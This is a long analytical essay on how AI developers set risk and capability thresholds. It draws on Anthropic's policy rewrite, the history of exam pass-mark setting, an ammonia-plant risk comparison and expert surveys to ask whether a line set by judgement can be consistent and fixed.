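The researchers acknowledge that the grades have limits. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. Scoring also involved judgement. The benchmark came from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, one of the graders, and others, so a critic who thinks nuclear safety is the wrong model for AI would not accept the scale. The graders do not conclude that companies should wait. Their criteria assume that a company can state a tolerance now, and many of the gaps they found have nothing to do with science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

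### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic got the highest grade, then replaced the graded framework two months later. Its explanation matters because no company had worked under such a framework for longer.

Anthropic's original policy spelled out the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left the higher levels largely open. Anthropic hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as conditions for launching a model and that other companies would copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could also show the evidence to other companies and governments and press them to act. It expected governments to be helping by the time models reached the highest levels, where one company could not provide the protection alone.

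The company thinks the first two hopes came true. To meet ASL-3, it built increasingly accurate classifiers that automatically screen what users type and what the model returns, and block content about chemical and biological weapons. It has kept ASL-3 safeguards running since May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

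Anthropic's hope of persuading others largely failed. It had expected a model to cross a threshold at a clear moment, but nine months after adopting the ASL-3 safeguards it still could not show whether the biological risk was low or high. It had added the safeguards as a precaution despite the uncertainty, but a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to slow down.

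Two of Anthropic's other reasons for the rewrite have nothing to do with the science of evaluation. The first was that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had made no progress. The second was that the protection needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

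Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, models in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and automated research. For each, Anthropic gives both its own plan and its recommendation for the industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models would not make even well-resourced attackers much more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security close to the second-highest of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to draft policy proposals for detecting and responding to such threats.

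The policy also makes fewer commitments in advance. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. The earlier policies listed controls, while the recommendations call for a convincing argument from each developer that its models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good argument. It would like independent third parties to judge, ideally backed by national regulation.

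To make up for the looser commitments, Anthropic publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine a report only if it covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that powerful, but only in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

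Even the surviving thresholds needed revision within weeks. Readers pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. These are quite different, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of improvement. In May it changed its threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely.

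People who think the science is immature see the rewrite as an admission of this by the company best placed to know. The reply is that ambiguity near a threshold does not make it useless. The ASL-3 threshold served its purpose by leading a company to build protections that it says it would otherwise have had less incentive to build, even though nobody could say whether the models had crossed it.

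How much the ambiguity matters depends on the cost of the response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm and that safeguards costing 2 units would prevent it. The safeguards are worth adopting if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%, so evidence that puts the chance somewhere between 10% and 50% is enough to justify them. If the only adequate response is a halt costing 30 units, the chance has to exceed 30%, and the same evidence doesn't settle whether to halt. If competitors carry on, so that the halt prevents only a third of the harm, the chance has to exceed 90%.

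Anthropic was in the first position with ASL-3 and expected to be in the third with the levels above it. A company is also most tempted to bias a classification when crossing a threshold could trigger a halt. Better tests would reduce the uncertainty, but dealing with the losses from a halt and with competitors who carry on would still require agreement between companies or a regulator. The rewrite is therefore strong evidence that a company cannot yet set the tests for its highest thresholds in advance, and much weaker evidence against thresholds whose safeguards it could adopt by mistake without serious loss.

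## The case that a line set by judgement is good enough

Someone can accept most of the critics' points about measurement and still want thresholds. On this third view, a threshold is meant to make a company act at a point it can't renegotiate, and a line set by expert judgement can do that. The line has to be public, so that outsiders can see when a model reaches it, and it has to stay fixed once results come in. It should also be cautious, so that a mistake usually leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

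Writers on AI have tended to argue for parts of this view. Koessler and colleagues want a limit fixed in advance, but they would derive it from a risk estimate. Newman and colleagues recommend the margin of safety. Anterola and colleagues come closest to the whole view. Their lowest cyber threshold doesn't depend on their estimate of harm, and they defend it partly because it would be hard to dispute. At the 2025 meeting that the OECD described, some participants doubted that precise limits suit such a new technology with so few past incidents. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people started discussing limits for it.

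The argument has a longer history in education, where examiners have to pick a pass mark and can't prove it is the right one.

### The dispute over pass marks

In *Standards and Criteria*, Gene Glass (1976) reviewed six ways of choosing the score that separates competent from incompetent candidates. He concluded that every attempt he knew of was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. He had met experts who set the mark at two-thirds, 70% or 90% without asking how hard the questions would be. On one standard reading test, 88% of second-grade pupils could pick out the word "girl" when they heard it, but only 56% could pick out "firm", although both questions tested the same spelling of the same sound. A pass mark of eight out of ten could therefore be lenient or harsh depending on which words the test used.

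He also doubted that competence begins at any particular point. Whatever minimum typing speed an employer sets for secretaries, some slower typist is doing the job. Toxicologists had already abandoned a similar idea, the minimal lethal dose, because no dose kills nearly every animal while a slightly smaller one kills none. The same objection applies to AI if a model's help to an attacker also increases gradually.

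The dispute over pass marks began in 1978, when Glass argued in a journal article that they were arbitrary. One of those who replied was James Popham, whose manual for teachers recommended pass marks such as ten correct answers out of fifteen. According to *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (Shepard, 1980), Popham granted that standards depend on judgement but denied that this makes them capricious, and thought teachers could set defensible ones. *Defining Educational Standards and Determining Their Reasonableness*, from the Saskatchewan School Boards Association, quotes a defence that describes careful standard setting as "the efforts of human beings to bring their best analytic powers to bear".

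Popham's reply addresses "arbitrary" only in the sense of "thoughtless". Shepard observes that however carefully judges choose a mark, the candidates just above it are almost indistinguishable from those just below. A good test can separate people far above the mark from people far below it, but its verdicts mean little near the mark.

Popham and others also argued that flawed standards are better than none. Shepard thinks this depends on the use. Someone has to decide whether a doctor may practise, so a test with an imperfect pass mark may well improve on the decision people would make without it. A school district that wants to know whether its maths programme is working doesn't have to divide pupils into passes and failures. Even where a decision is unavoidable, the benefits of the standard have to outweigh the harm from misclassifying people. Releasing an AI model is like licensing a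 doctor in that the decision is unavoidable, because a company either releases the model or doesn't, whether or not anyone has drawn a line.

Glass doubted that an arbitrary standard is always better than none, and proposed judging change instead. People who can't agree on what counts as good reading can usually agree on whether reading has improved or got worse. He admitted that someone would still have to decide how large a decline calls for action. The proposal is weaker for AI, because dangerous capabilities are expected to rise, and comparing each model only with the last can hide a large total increase.

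The argument soon died down without agreement on a theory, and examiners carried on setting pass marks. Cizek (1996) reports in *Setting Passing Scores* that early practitioners often assumed that a correct mark existed and that their task was to find it, but that many specialists later gave up this assumption. He compares standard setting to due process in law, and holds that a mark is sound if people reached it by following a sensible procedure laid down beforehand.

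The profession's 1985 guidelines set out some of what this requires. Testers should explain which method they used and why, describe the judges' qualifications, and say how many people the mark is likely to misclassify. AI developers could publish the same information about their thresholds without waiting for better science.

### How a panel sets a mark

In 1971 the psychologist William Angoff proposed what Cizek describes as the most widely used method of its kind. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates, question by question, the chance that this person would answer correctly. The judge adds up these chances to get a pass mark. A judge who estimates an 80% chance for every question on a ten-question test would set the mark at eight. The panel then averages its members' marks, often after they have seen one another's ratings and had a chance to revise their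 own.

Cizek gives an example in which 13 judges set the pass mark for a ten-question test. In the first round the strictest judge wanted 82% and the most lenient 57%, with an average of 72.6%. In the second round the range narrowed to 63% to 79%, while the average barely moved, to 73.8%. The panel therefore recommended a pass mark of eight correct answers. Rounded up to a whole question, every judge's second-round mark was either seven or eight. On a hundred-question test, the same judges would have been up to 16 questions apart.

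This suggests that a line drawn by judgement is robust when frontier models improve in large steps, because experts who place the threshold at slightly different points between two models will still agree on how to classify both. The choice matters more when models improve gradually and one falls between the experts' thresholds.

Panel averages also vary less than individual ratings. If the first-round ratings in the example were independent, the averages of two such panels would usually fall within about five points of each other, although two of these judges differed by 25. Shepard reports that studies comparing panels found similar averages. She warns that the averages hide considerable disagreement among the judges, and would rather examine the reasons for it. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, add that bringing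 in several panels is expensive, so many marks rest on only one. In those cases nobody knows how much a second panel's mark would have differed.

Agreement after discussion does not prove that the judges have learned anything. Research that Cizek summarises suggests that discussion can push people further towards the view they already favoured, especially on subjective questions. Recording judgements privately and structuring the discussion reduce this effect.

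A 1993 review for the National Academy of Education called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges may be unable to form a stable picture of the borderline candidate. Cizek noted three years later that researchers had done little to test whether judges can do this. The problem would be worse for AI. A company could ask biologists how likely a model would be to pass each test if it could only just give a novice dangerous help. But no biologist has seen a model known to be borderline in this sense, whereas teachers have met many borderline students.

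Changing the method moved pass marks further than changing the panel did. Glass describes a study in which Andrew and Hecht had the same eight judges set a pass mark for a 180-question professional examination by two methods. In the Nedelsky method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. In the Ebel method, they group questions by importance and difficulty and estimate how many in each group such a candidate would get right. The Nedelsky method gave a pass mark of 46% and the Ebel method gave 69%.

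Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would have passed at the lower mark and 7% at the higher one. Both figures depend on his assumptions about the difficulty of the questions and the spread of scores. Shepard reports a smaller but still serious gap in the results of an actual surgery examination, where 23% of candidates failed under the Nedelsky method and 46% under a variant of Ebel's.

Part of the gap comes from the Nedelsky method's arithmetic. A candidate who can't choose between two remaining answers has a 50% chance of being right, and one who has eliminated every wrong answer has a 100% chance. The method allows nothing in between, so judges who hesitate to promise certainty end up at 50%. Defenders replied that each method defines competence differently. Shepard rejects this excuse when the people using the marks call both results "competence" and can't see the difference. An AI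 developer that labels a model "High" has the same duty to explain the procedure behind the label.

Some methods require less imagination from the judges. The judges identify people they know to be competent or incompetent, then look for the score that best separates the two groups. The result still depends on who counts as competent. In New Jersey, a pass mark chosen this way for an eleventh-grade maths test would have let every pupil pass, possibly because the weakest had already left school. The method can't be used for catastrophic AI risks, because nobody has a set of models known to have caused catastrophes to compare with the harmless ones.

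### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Educational tests have thousands of candidates, so a more direct comparison for AI risk is an industry that estimates the chance of rare disasters. A European project called ASSURANCE tested how well analysts in one such industry agree. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven expert teams from different countries assessed the same ammonia storage site between 1998 and 2001.

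The site had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the plant and had their questions answered. Each used its own methods, and six of the seven calculated probabilities. The seventh counted the independent failures that would have to coincide to cause an accident.

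The teams' estimates for the same events varied widely. For a break or disconnection at the arm that connects a truck to the plant, the highest yearly probability was about 25,000 times the lowest. The coordinators traced some of the disagreement to trivial causes, such as different assumptions about the length of pipe or the number of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate with common figures. For nine of the 11 accident types in the final comparison, the highest estimate was then between 6 and 615 times the lowest. For the truck arm the factor was still 14,000, mainly because one team had added three possible causes for which it had no data and had to guess. Without that team, it would have been 40.

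Estimates of the consequences differed too. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

| What the teams estimated | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the truck arm breaks or disconnects, after recalculation | 1.5 in 10 million | 2.1 in 1,000 |
| How far a lethal concentration of gas spreads from a burst pressurised tank | 570 m | 3,800 m |
| The same for a burst tank on a ship | 65 m | 10,000 m |
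| Average radius of the zone where a resident's yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| The same for a risk above 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m |
| Deaths in an accident of a size expected once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 |

Unclear wording accounted for part of this. Asked about a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that its whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall still held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof had failed. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore urge analysts to define such events precisely. They also blame the analysts' own choices of data, models and simplifications, which would remain even with better knowledge of ammonia. They call this operational uncertainty.

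The results suggest that a precise numerical risk threshold will not ensure consistent decisions. A planner would keep housing 570 metres or 3,800 metres from the pressurised tanks, depending on which team's analysis they followed. If analysts disagree this much about a well-understood chemical, whether an AI model met a requirement to add less than one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe would depend heavily on who did the calculation.

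But all seven teams identified the most important hazards. The six that calculated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents were the most likely, and all six named the same one as least likely. They ranked accidents more reliably than they estimated probabilities, which supports using experts to rank dangers even when their numbers can't be trusted.

They also agreed on a decision, because every team that made the calculation put the site over the Dutch limit that the project used for comparison. Under that limit, the yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people must stay below 0.001 ÷ N². At one chance in 100,000, that allows ten deaths, and the teams' estimates ran from 20 to 2,000. The coordinators had invented a dense population around the plant to make differences visible, which pushed the results well above the limit. With a more realistic population, some teams might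 have put the site over the limit and others under it.

The exercise measured only how closely the six teams agreed. No accident happened that could have shown which team was right, and the teams drew on similar published failure data, so they could all have made the same error.

### When disagreement changes the decision

One way to handle such disagreement is to weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be. Glass discussed a version of this for examinations. An examiner judges how bad it is to fail a student who would have succeeded and how bad it is to pass one who will go on to fail, then picks the mark with the lowest total harm. He objected that people would disagree widely about these judgements, so the mark would still be arbitrary.

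The objection is weaker when one mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose using safeguards means losing 1 unit of value, but prevents a loss of 100 units if the model is dangerous. By the reasoning that supports Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 safeguards, the safeguards in this example are worth using whenever the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

Whether the line falls between two experts' estimates matters more than how far apart the estimates are. Experts who put the probability at 2% and 20% disagree by a factor of ten, but both should want the safeguards. If they put it at 0.3% and 5%, a factor of 17, only the second should want them. However, estimates as far apart as those for the truck arm will fall on opposite sides of most lines anyone would draw.

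A regulator can still reach a decision with the second pair. If the first expert is right, adopting the safeguards wastes 0.7 units, because they cost 1 and save only 0.3 on average. If the second is right, going without them loses 4 units. A regulator who trusts both experts equally would use the average probability, 2.65%, and adopt the safeguards. Going without them would make sense only if she gave the second expert less than about 15% of the weight.

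The values placed on the outcomes are still judgements, and they can matter as much as the probabilities. If the loss is 10 units instead of 100, the line moves from 1% to 10%, and the experts who said 2% and 20% are now on opposite sides of it. If the loss is 1,000, the line falls to 0.1%, and the experts who said 0.3% and 5% are now on the same side. If the loss is 100 but safeguards stop only half of it, the line doubles from 1% to 2%. So Glass was right that the calculation doesn't get rid of arbitrariness, but it does let people see whether their disagreement about these values affects what they should do.

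The cost of caution can also be easy to miss in a single decision. If a company applies these safeguards to ten models and each has a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, it spends 10 units to prevent an expected loss of 3. A line set far too low would also exhaust the patience of staff and customers. The case for judgement is therefore strongest for cheap safeguards, and much weaker when the only adequate response is a halt.

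It can also be unclear whether a lower or a higher line is more cautious. The education researcher Richard Jaeger advised taking the lowest pass mark proposed by any of the groups with a stake in a test. As Cizek notes, this assumes something about how serious the two errors are relative to each other. The lowest mark protects candidates from failing unfairly, but for a medical licence, patients might prefer the highest. The equivalent for an AI threshold is adopting the line of the most worried group, which protects the public from misuse but disadvantages people who would benefit from an unrestricted model. Even with better measurement, someone has to choose whom to protect.

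### Keeping the line where it is

The argument for judgement fails if the people who draw the line move it whenever they dislike the results. This has happened many times in testing. Shepard recounts that Georgia set a very low pass mark for its teachers' examination, then lowered it further to be safe. Too few candidates passed to fill the available jobs, so the state discarded that mark and chose one that produced enough teachers. The committee behind an American licensing examination for landscape architects switched from the Angoff method of setting pass marks to the Nedelsky method so that more people would pass.

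Shepard thinks that a wide range of pass marks is usually credible, and that examiners should openly consider how many people they want to pass when choosing a mark within it. That makes sense for a licensing board facing a shortage of teachers, but it is harder to defend for an AI company, which earns money from the models it passes.

Keeping a bad line also does harm. By Glass's account, a Florida school district in 1975 replaced its definition of mental disability, an IQ below 75, with one that combined several cut-offs. Nobody had worked out how many pupils would meet the new definition. Many pupils moved into ordinary classes whose teachers weren't trained to teach them, and after a chaotic month the district went back to the old rule. Glass thought the district should have aimed for a small change, watched the effects and then gone further.

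Examiners have found ways to let results influence a pass mark without letting anyone choose it afterwards. Nedelsky's method included an adjustment for unusually easy or hard questions, and he wanted instructors to agree on it before they saw any scores. Under the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee's method, judges state in advance the highest and lowest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the results then determine the pass mark within those limits.

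Suppose the judges accept pass marks from 60% to 75% and failure rates from 5% to 30%. Hofstee's method draws a straight line from the highest mark and lowest failure rate to the lowest mark and highest failure rate. If 15% of candidates score below 69%, the pass mark is 69%, because that combination lies on the line. Occasionally no combination in the results lies on the line, and the method gives no answer. An AI developer could likewise publish how far a threshold may move, what evidence would move it, and who would decide.

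The AI record is mixed by this standard. OpenAI kept the wording of its Critical threshold when Astra reached it, although doing so was somewhat to its disadvantage. Anthropic may have had good reasons for replacing its AI research threshold, but a threshold doesn't serve its purpose in this argument if a company can replace it just after a difficult classification.

Companies have also chosen different lines, most visibly for cyberattacks. Countries can have different voting ages without much trouble because a 16-year-old can't simply choose to vote in the country with the lowest one, but a criminal can choose between AI models. If several companies offer models of similar ability, the public's exposure depends largely on the company with the weakest line. Conventional lines are therefore easier to defend when a regulator sets them, or when companies adopt a common minimum, than when each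 company sets its own.

Shepard notes that an outside agency usually runs certification tests, and Cizek notes that a panel of judges only recommends a pass mark, which another body may reject or adjust. An AI developer typically writes the threshold, tests the model, interprets the results and decides on the release, so its judgement lacks the separation of roles that helps make an examiner's judgement acceptable.

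## Do experts put the line in the same place?

The teams that assessed the ammonia plant disagreed about probabilities but agreed on the decision. Whether AI experts would do as well depends partly on what they have to agree about. They might agree on principles, such as whether outsiders should be able to check a threshold, or on estimates of risk, such as the chance that AI causes a disaster by 2030. They might also agree on where to place thresholds and how to classify models, which decide what happens to a particular model.

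Experts may agree on principles or risk estimates but disagree on where to place a threshold or how to classify a model. They can agree on the size of a risk and still tolerate different amounts of it, or disagree about its size and still reach the same decision. The complaint that competent people would draw the line elsewhere is about placement and classification, but most of the evidence is about principles and estimates.

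### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two panels read the same evidence on 20 models and decide whether each has crossed a threshold. The table counts their verdicts.

| | Panel B: crossed | Panel B: not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A: crossed | 9 | 3 |
| Panel A: not crossed | 3 | 5 |

The panels agree on 14 of the 20 models, or 70%. But they would often agree even if they were guessing. Each panel says "crossed" for 12 models, which is 60% of them. If both gave that answer at random 60% of the time, they would both say "crossed" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of models and both say "not crossed" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance alone would therefore produce 52% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for yes-or-no verdicts, is the share of the remaining 48% that the panels achieved:

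kappa = (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites field trials of the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

Kappa also depends on which models the panels see. Suppose they agree that 18 of the 20 models are harmless, and each flags one model that the other clears. They agree 90% of the time, but we would expect 90.5% agreement by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. The low figure is fair because the panels haven't agreed that any model is dangerous. Experts who review only old, weak models will look almost unanimous, but this won't show whether they would agree about a model near the line.

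When judges give scores instead of verdicts, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored rather than differences between the judges.

### Agreement on principles

In autumn 2024 the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, surveyed experts about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for some of the statements.

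| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on models of how attacks would work | 1.05 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on uplift studies | 0.61 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
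| Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on those of other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Risk thresholds should not work as a strict rule for release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Support weakens as the statements come closer to setting a specific threshold. Participants clearly wanted thresholds to be justified, but they were lukewarm about most ways of justifying them. Three methods of setting a risk threshold received almost equal support, and these could lead to very different limits. The limits other industries use already differ by a factor of 100,000.

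An average near zero can mean that most people had no strong view or that two opposing groups cancelled each other out, so Schuett and colleagues also report the standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings typically lie from the average. It was highest, at 0.97, for the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute. It would have been 1 if half the participants had somewhat agreed and the other half had somewhat disagreed. Experts were almost as divided, at 0.96, over whether capability thresholds should decide if a company pauses development, the most expensive thing a threshold can require. By contrast, participants seemed undecided about whether thresholds should be expressed in numbers, since 32% neither agreed nor disagreed.

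Participants who worked in the private sector were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues recommend. Their average was −0.08, against 0.70 for everyone else. Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the size of this gap is uncertain (95% interval 0.36 to 1.2). The gap still matters because company staff write most of the thresholds now in use. Private-sector participants were also less worried about the limitations of current model evaluations, averaging 0.67 against 1.46.

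Some of the agreement may be only about wording. The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" had an average score of 1.47, one of the highest in the survey. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the statement could mean either that a threshold should survive changes in technology or that it should be updated often. Two people who strongly agreed with it might want opposite things.

Shared reading may also explain some of the agreement. In a separate public consultation, the 45 participants most often recommended the paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, and Schuett also led the survey. Few people took part in both the survey and the consultation, but people in a small field tend to read the same papers.

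The survey also can't show that experts support thresholds, because no question asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and some participants doubted that they are in their written comments. About 160 people answered the first set of statements and only about 113 answered the last. The survey also didn't ask where any particular line should be, such as how much help to a novice is too much, or whether a named model gives that much.

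### Estimates of catastrophe

In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts for numbers. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

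The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each gave estimates only for the kinds they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risk, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

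The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was. They agreed more on the typical level of harm, which they mostly put around the middle of the scale. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about catastrophe for risks with no past record, such as misaligned AI systems, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, than for risks people can already observe, such as cybercrime. Disagreement about catastrophe is a problem for thresholds because most companies define them in terms of catastrophic harm.

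The experts may have disagreed more than the published intervals suggest. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of individual answers. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so the standard deviation of the individual answers must have been roughly 14 to 31 percentage points to produce this interval. With an average of 21.5%, some experts could have thought a catastrophe very unlikely while others thought it about as likely as not.

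Whether this spread matters depends on how burdensome the response is. An expert who said 2% and one who said 40% might both want safeguards that impose little burden, but they would give opposite advice about a halt that was worthwhile only above 30%. Saeri and colleagues observe that many systems of risk regulation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

They use a 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, "not an objective threshold", and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. False information averaged 12.8%, but its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes values below the line.

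They had already made one such change, raising the bar for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion in a pilot to $100 billion, because some risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year. But they left the top of the next level down, "severe", at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fit neither level. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion a year in added cybercrime would fall in that gap. Two experts who both expected a loss of that size might choose different levels, and would then appear to disagree about the future.

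The ammonia plant results suggested that experts can rank dangers even when their probability estimates vary, but this panel's answers only modestly support that idea. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, which is too close to rank them. Experts also named the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of experts named it, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked three of the 24 risks at random.

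Even where the panel agreed, its members may have shared a bias. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues also note that in earlier research, specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than did superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The experts also saw one another's answers between rounds, as is standard in a Delphi study. Their final answers were therefore not independent, which limits what their agreement can prove.

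### Nine experts and one kind of ransomware attack

Deriving a threshold from harm requires an estimate of how much harm a given capability would add. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists for such estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part.

All nine experts considered the same scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in its internet-facing software, steals and encrypts its data, and demands money. Murray and colleagues split the risk into the number of such groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance of succeeding at each step of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. They estimated these values for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, then asked the experts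 how the values would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. The tasks came from two collections, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws.

The researchers followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first worked alone and answered every question with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Superforecasters then ran an online workshop where the experts compared their estimates and reasons. Afterwards, the experts gave new estimates in private, and the researchers combined these mathematically without asking the group to agree on one answer. Estimating in private should reduce the pressure to conform, as on pass-mark panels.

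Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain in their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), that they rely on experts because there is so little data on harm from AI. They ask the experts for a range because a single number would hide how unsure they are. They prefer numbers to words such as "significantly" because a forecast in words is much harder to prove wrong.

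The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread in quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while the spread in probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues caution that part of this may be an artefact, since probabilities are capped at 100% and estimates of the number of criminals are not.

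Whether or not the widening spread is an artefact, it matters for thresholds based on harm. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for $10 million of harm. Two experts agree that a model would raise the success rate to 12%. One expects 120 attacks a year, or $14.4 million of harm, while the other expects 300 attacks, or $36 million. If the threshold is a doubling of harm, only the second expert's estimate crosses it, even though both agree on how much the model helps each attacker. The widening spread also suggests that experts would agree least about the most capable models, which are the ones thresholds are meant for.

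Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value about a third of the figure for a world without AI help, which implies that AI would make attackers worse off. Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one of the factors, regardless of difficulty. An expert could sincerely believe either thing, but on a panel of nine, one mistake can have a large effect on the results.

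The researchers also tested whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group, by checking whether each expert gave wider ranges on the questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. (This is unrelated to the kappa of 0.38 above and doesn't measure how well the experts agreed.) Some experts were evidently confident even when their answers were far from the group's, so it isn't safe to settle a disagreement by giving more weight to the most confident experts.

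A small chance of enormous losses pulled the average of the experts' combined estimate of total harm above the 75th percentile. A threshold based on average harm could therefore lead to a different decision from one based on median harm, even with the same expert answers.

Murray and colleagues also simulated a panel by prompting one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of reliability because five versions of one model are hardly independent judges. They also sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could do a harder task, even though they were told in the prompt that it could do all the easier ones.

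The study used one scenario and nine volunteers, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They say they published them because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Here the experts disagreed mostly about how many attacks there would be and how much they would cost, which research on criminals might clarify better than more tests of models. Specialists' forecasts of biological risk also vary widely.

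### When judges lean in different directions

Trained people can disagree even when they work from the same instructions, as a study of a different task shows. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists use the same scoring guide to rate 360 language model replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The guide had eight factors covering safety and quality. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, while researchers usually want at least 0.40.

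The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be deadly, and least about replies on attention-deficit disorder. Their ratings also tended to differ in a consistent direction, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to treatment. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and another gave more weight to cultural background.

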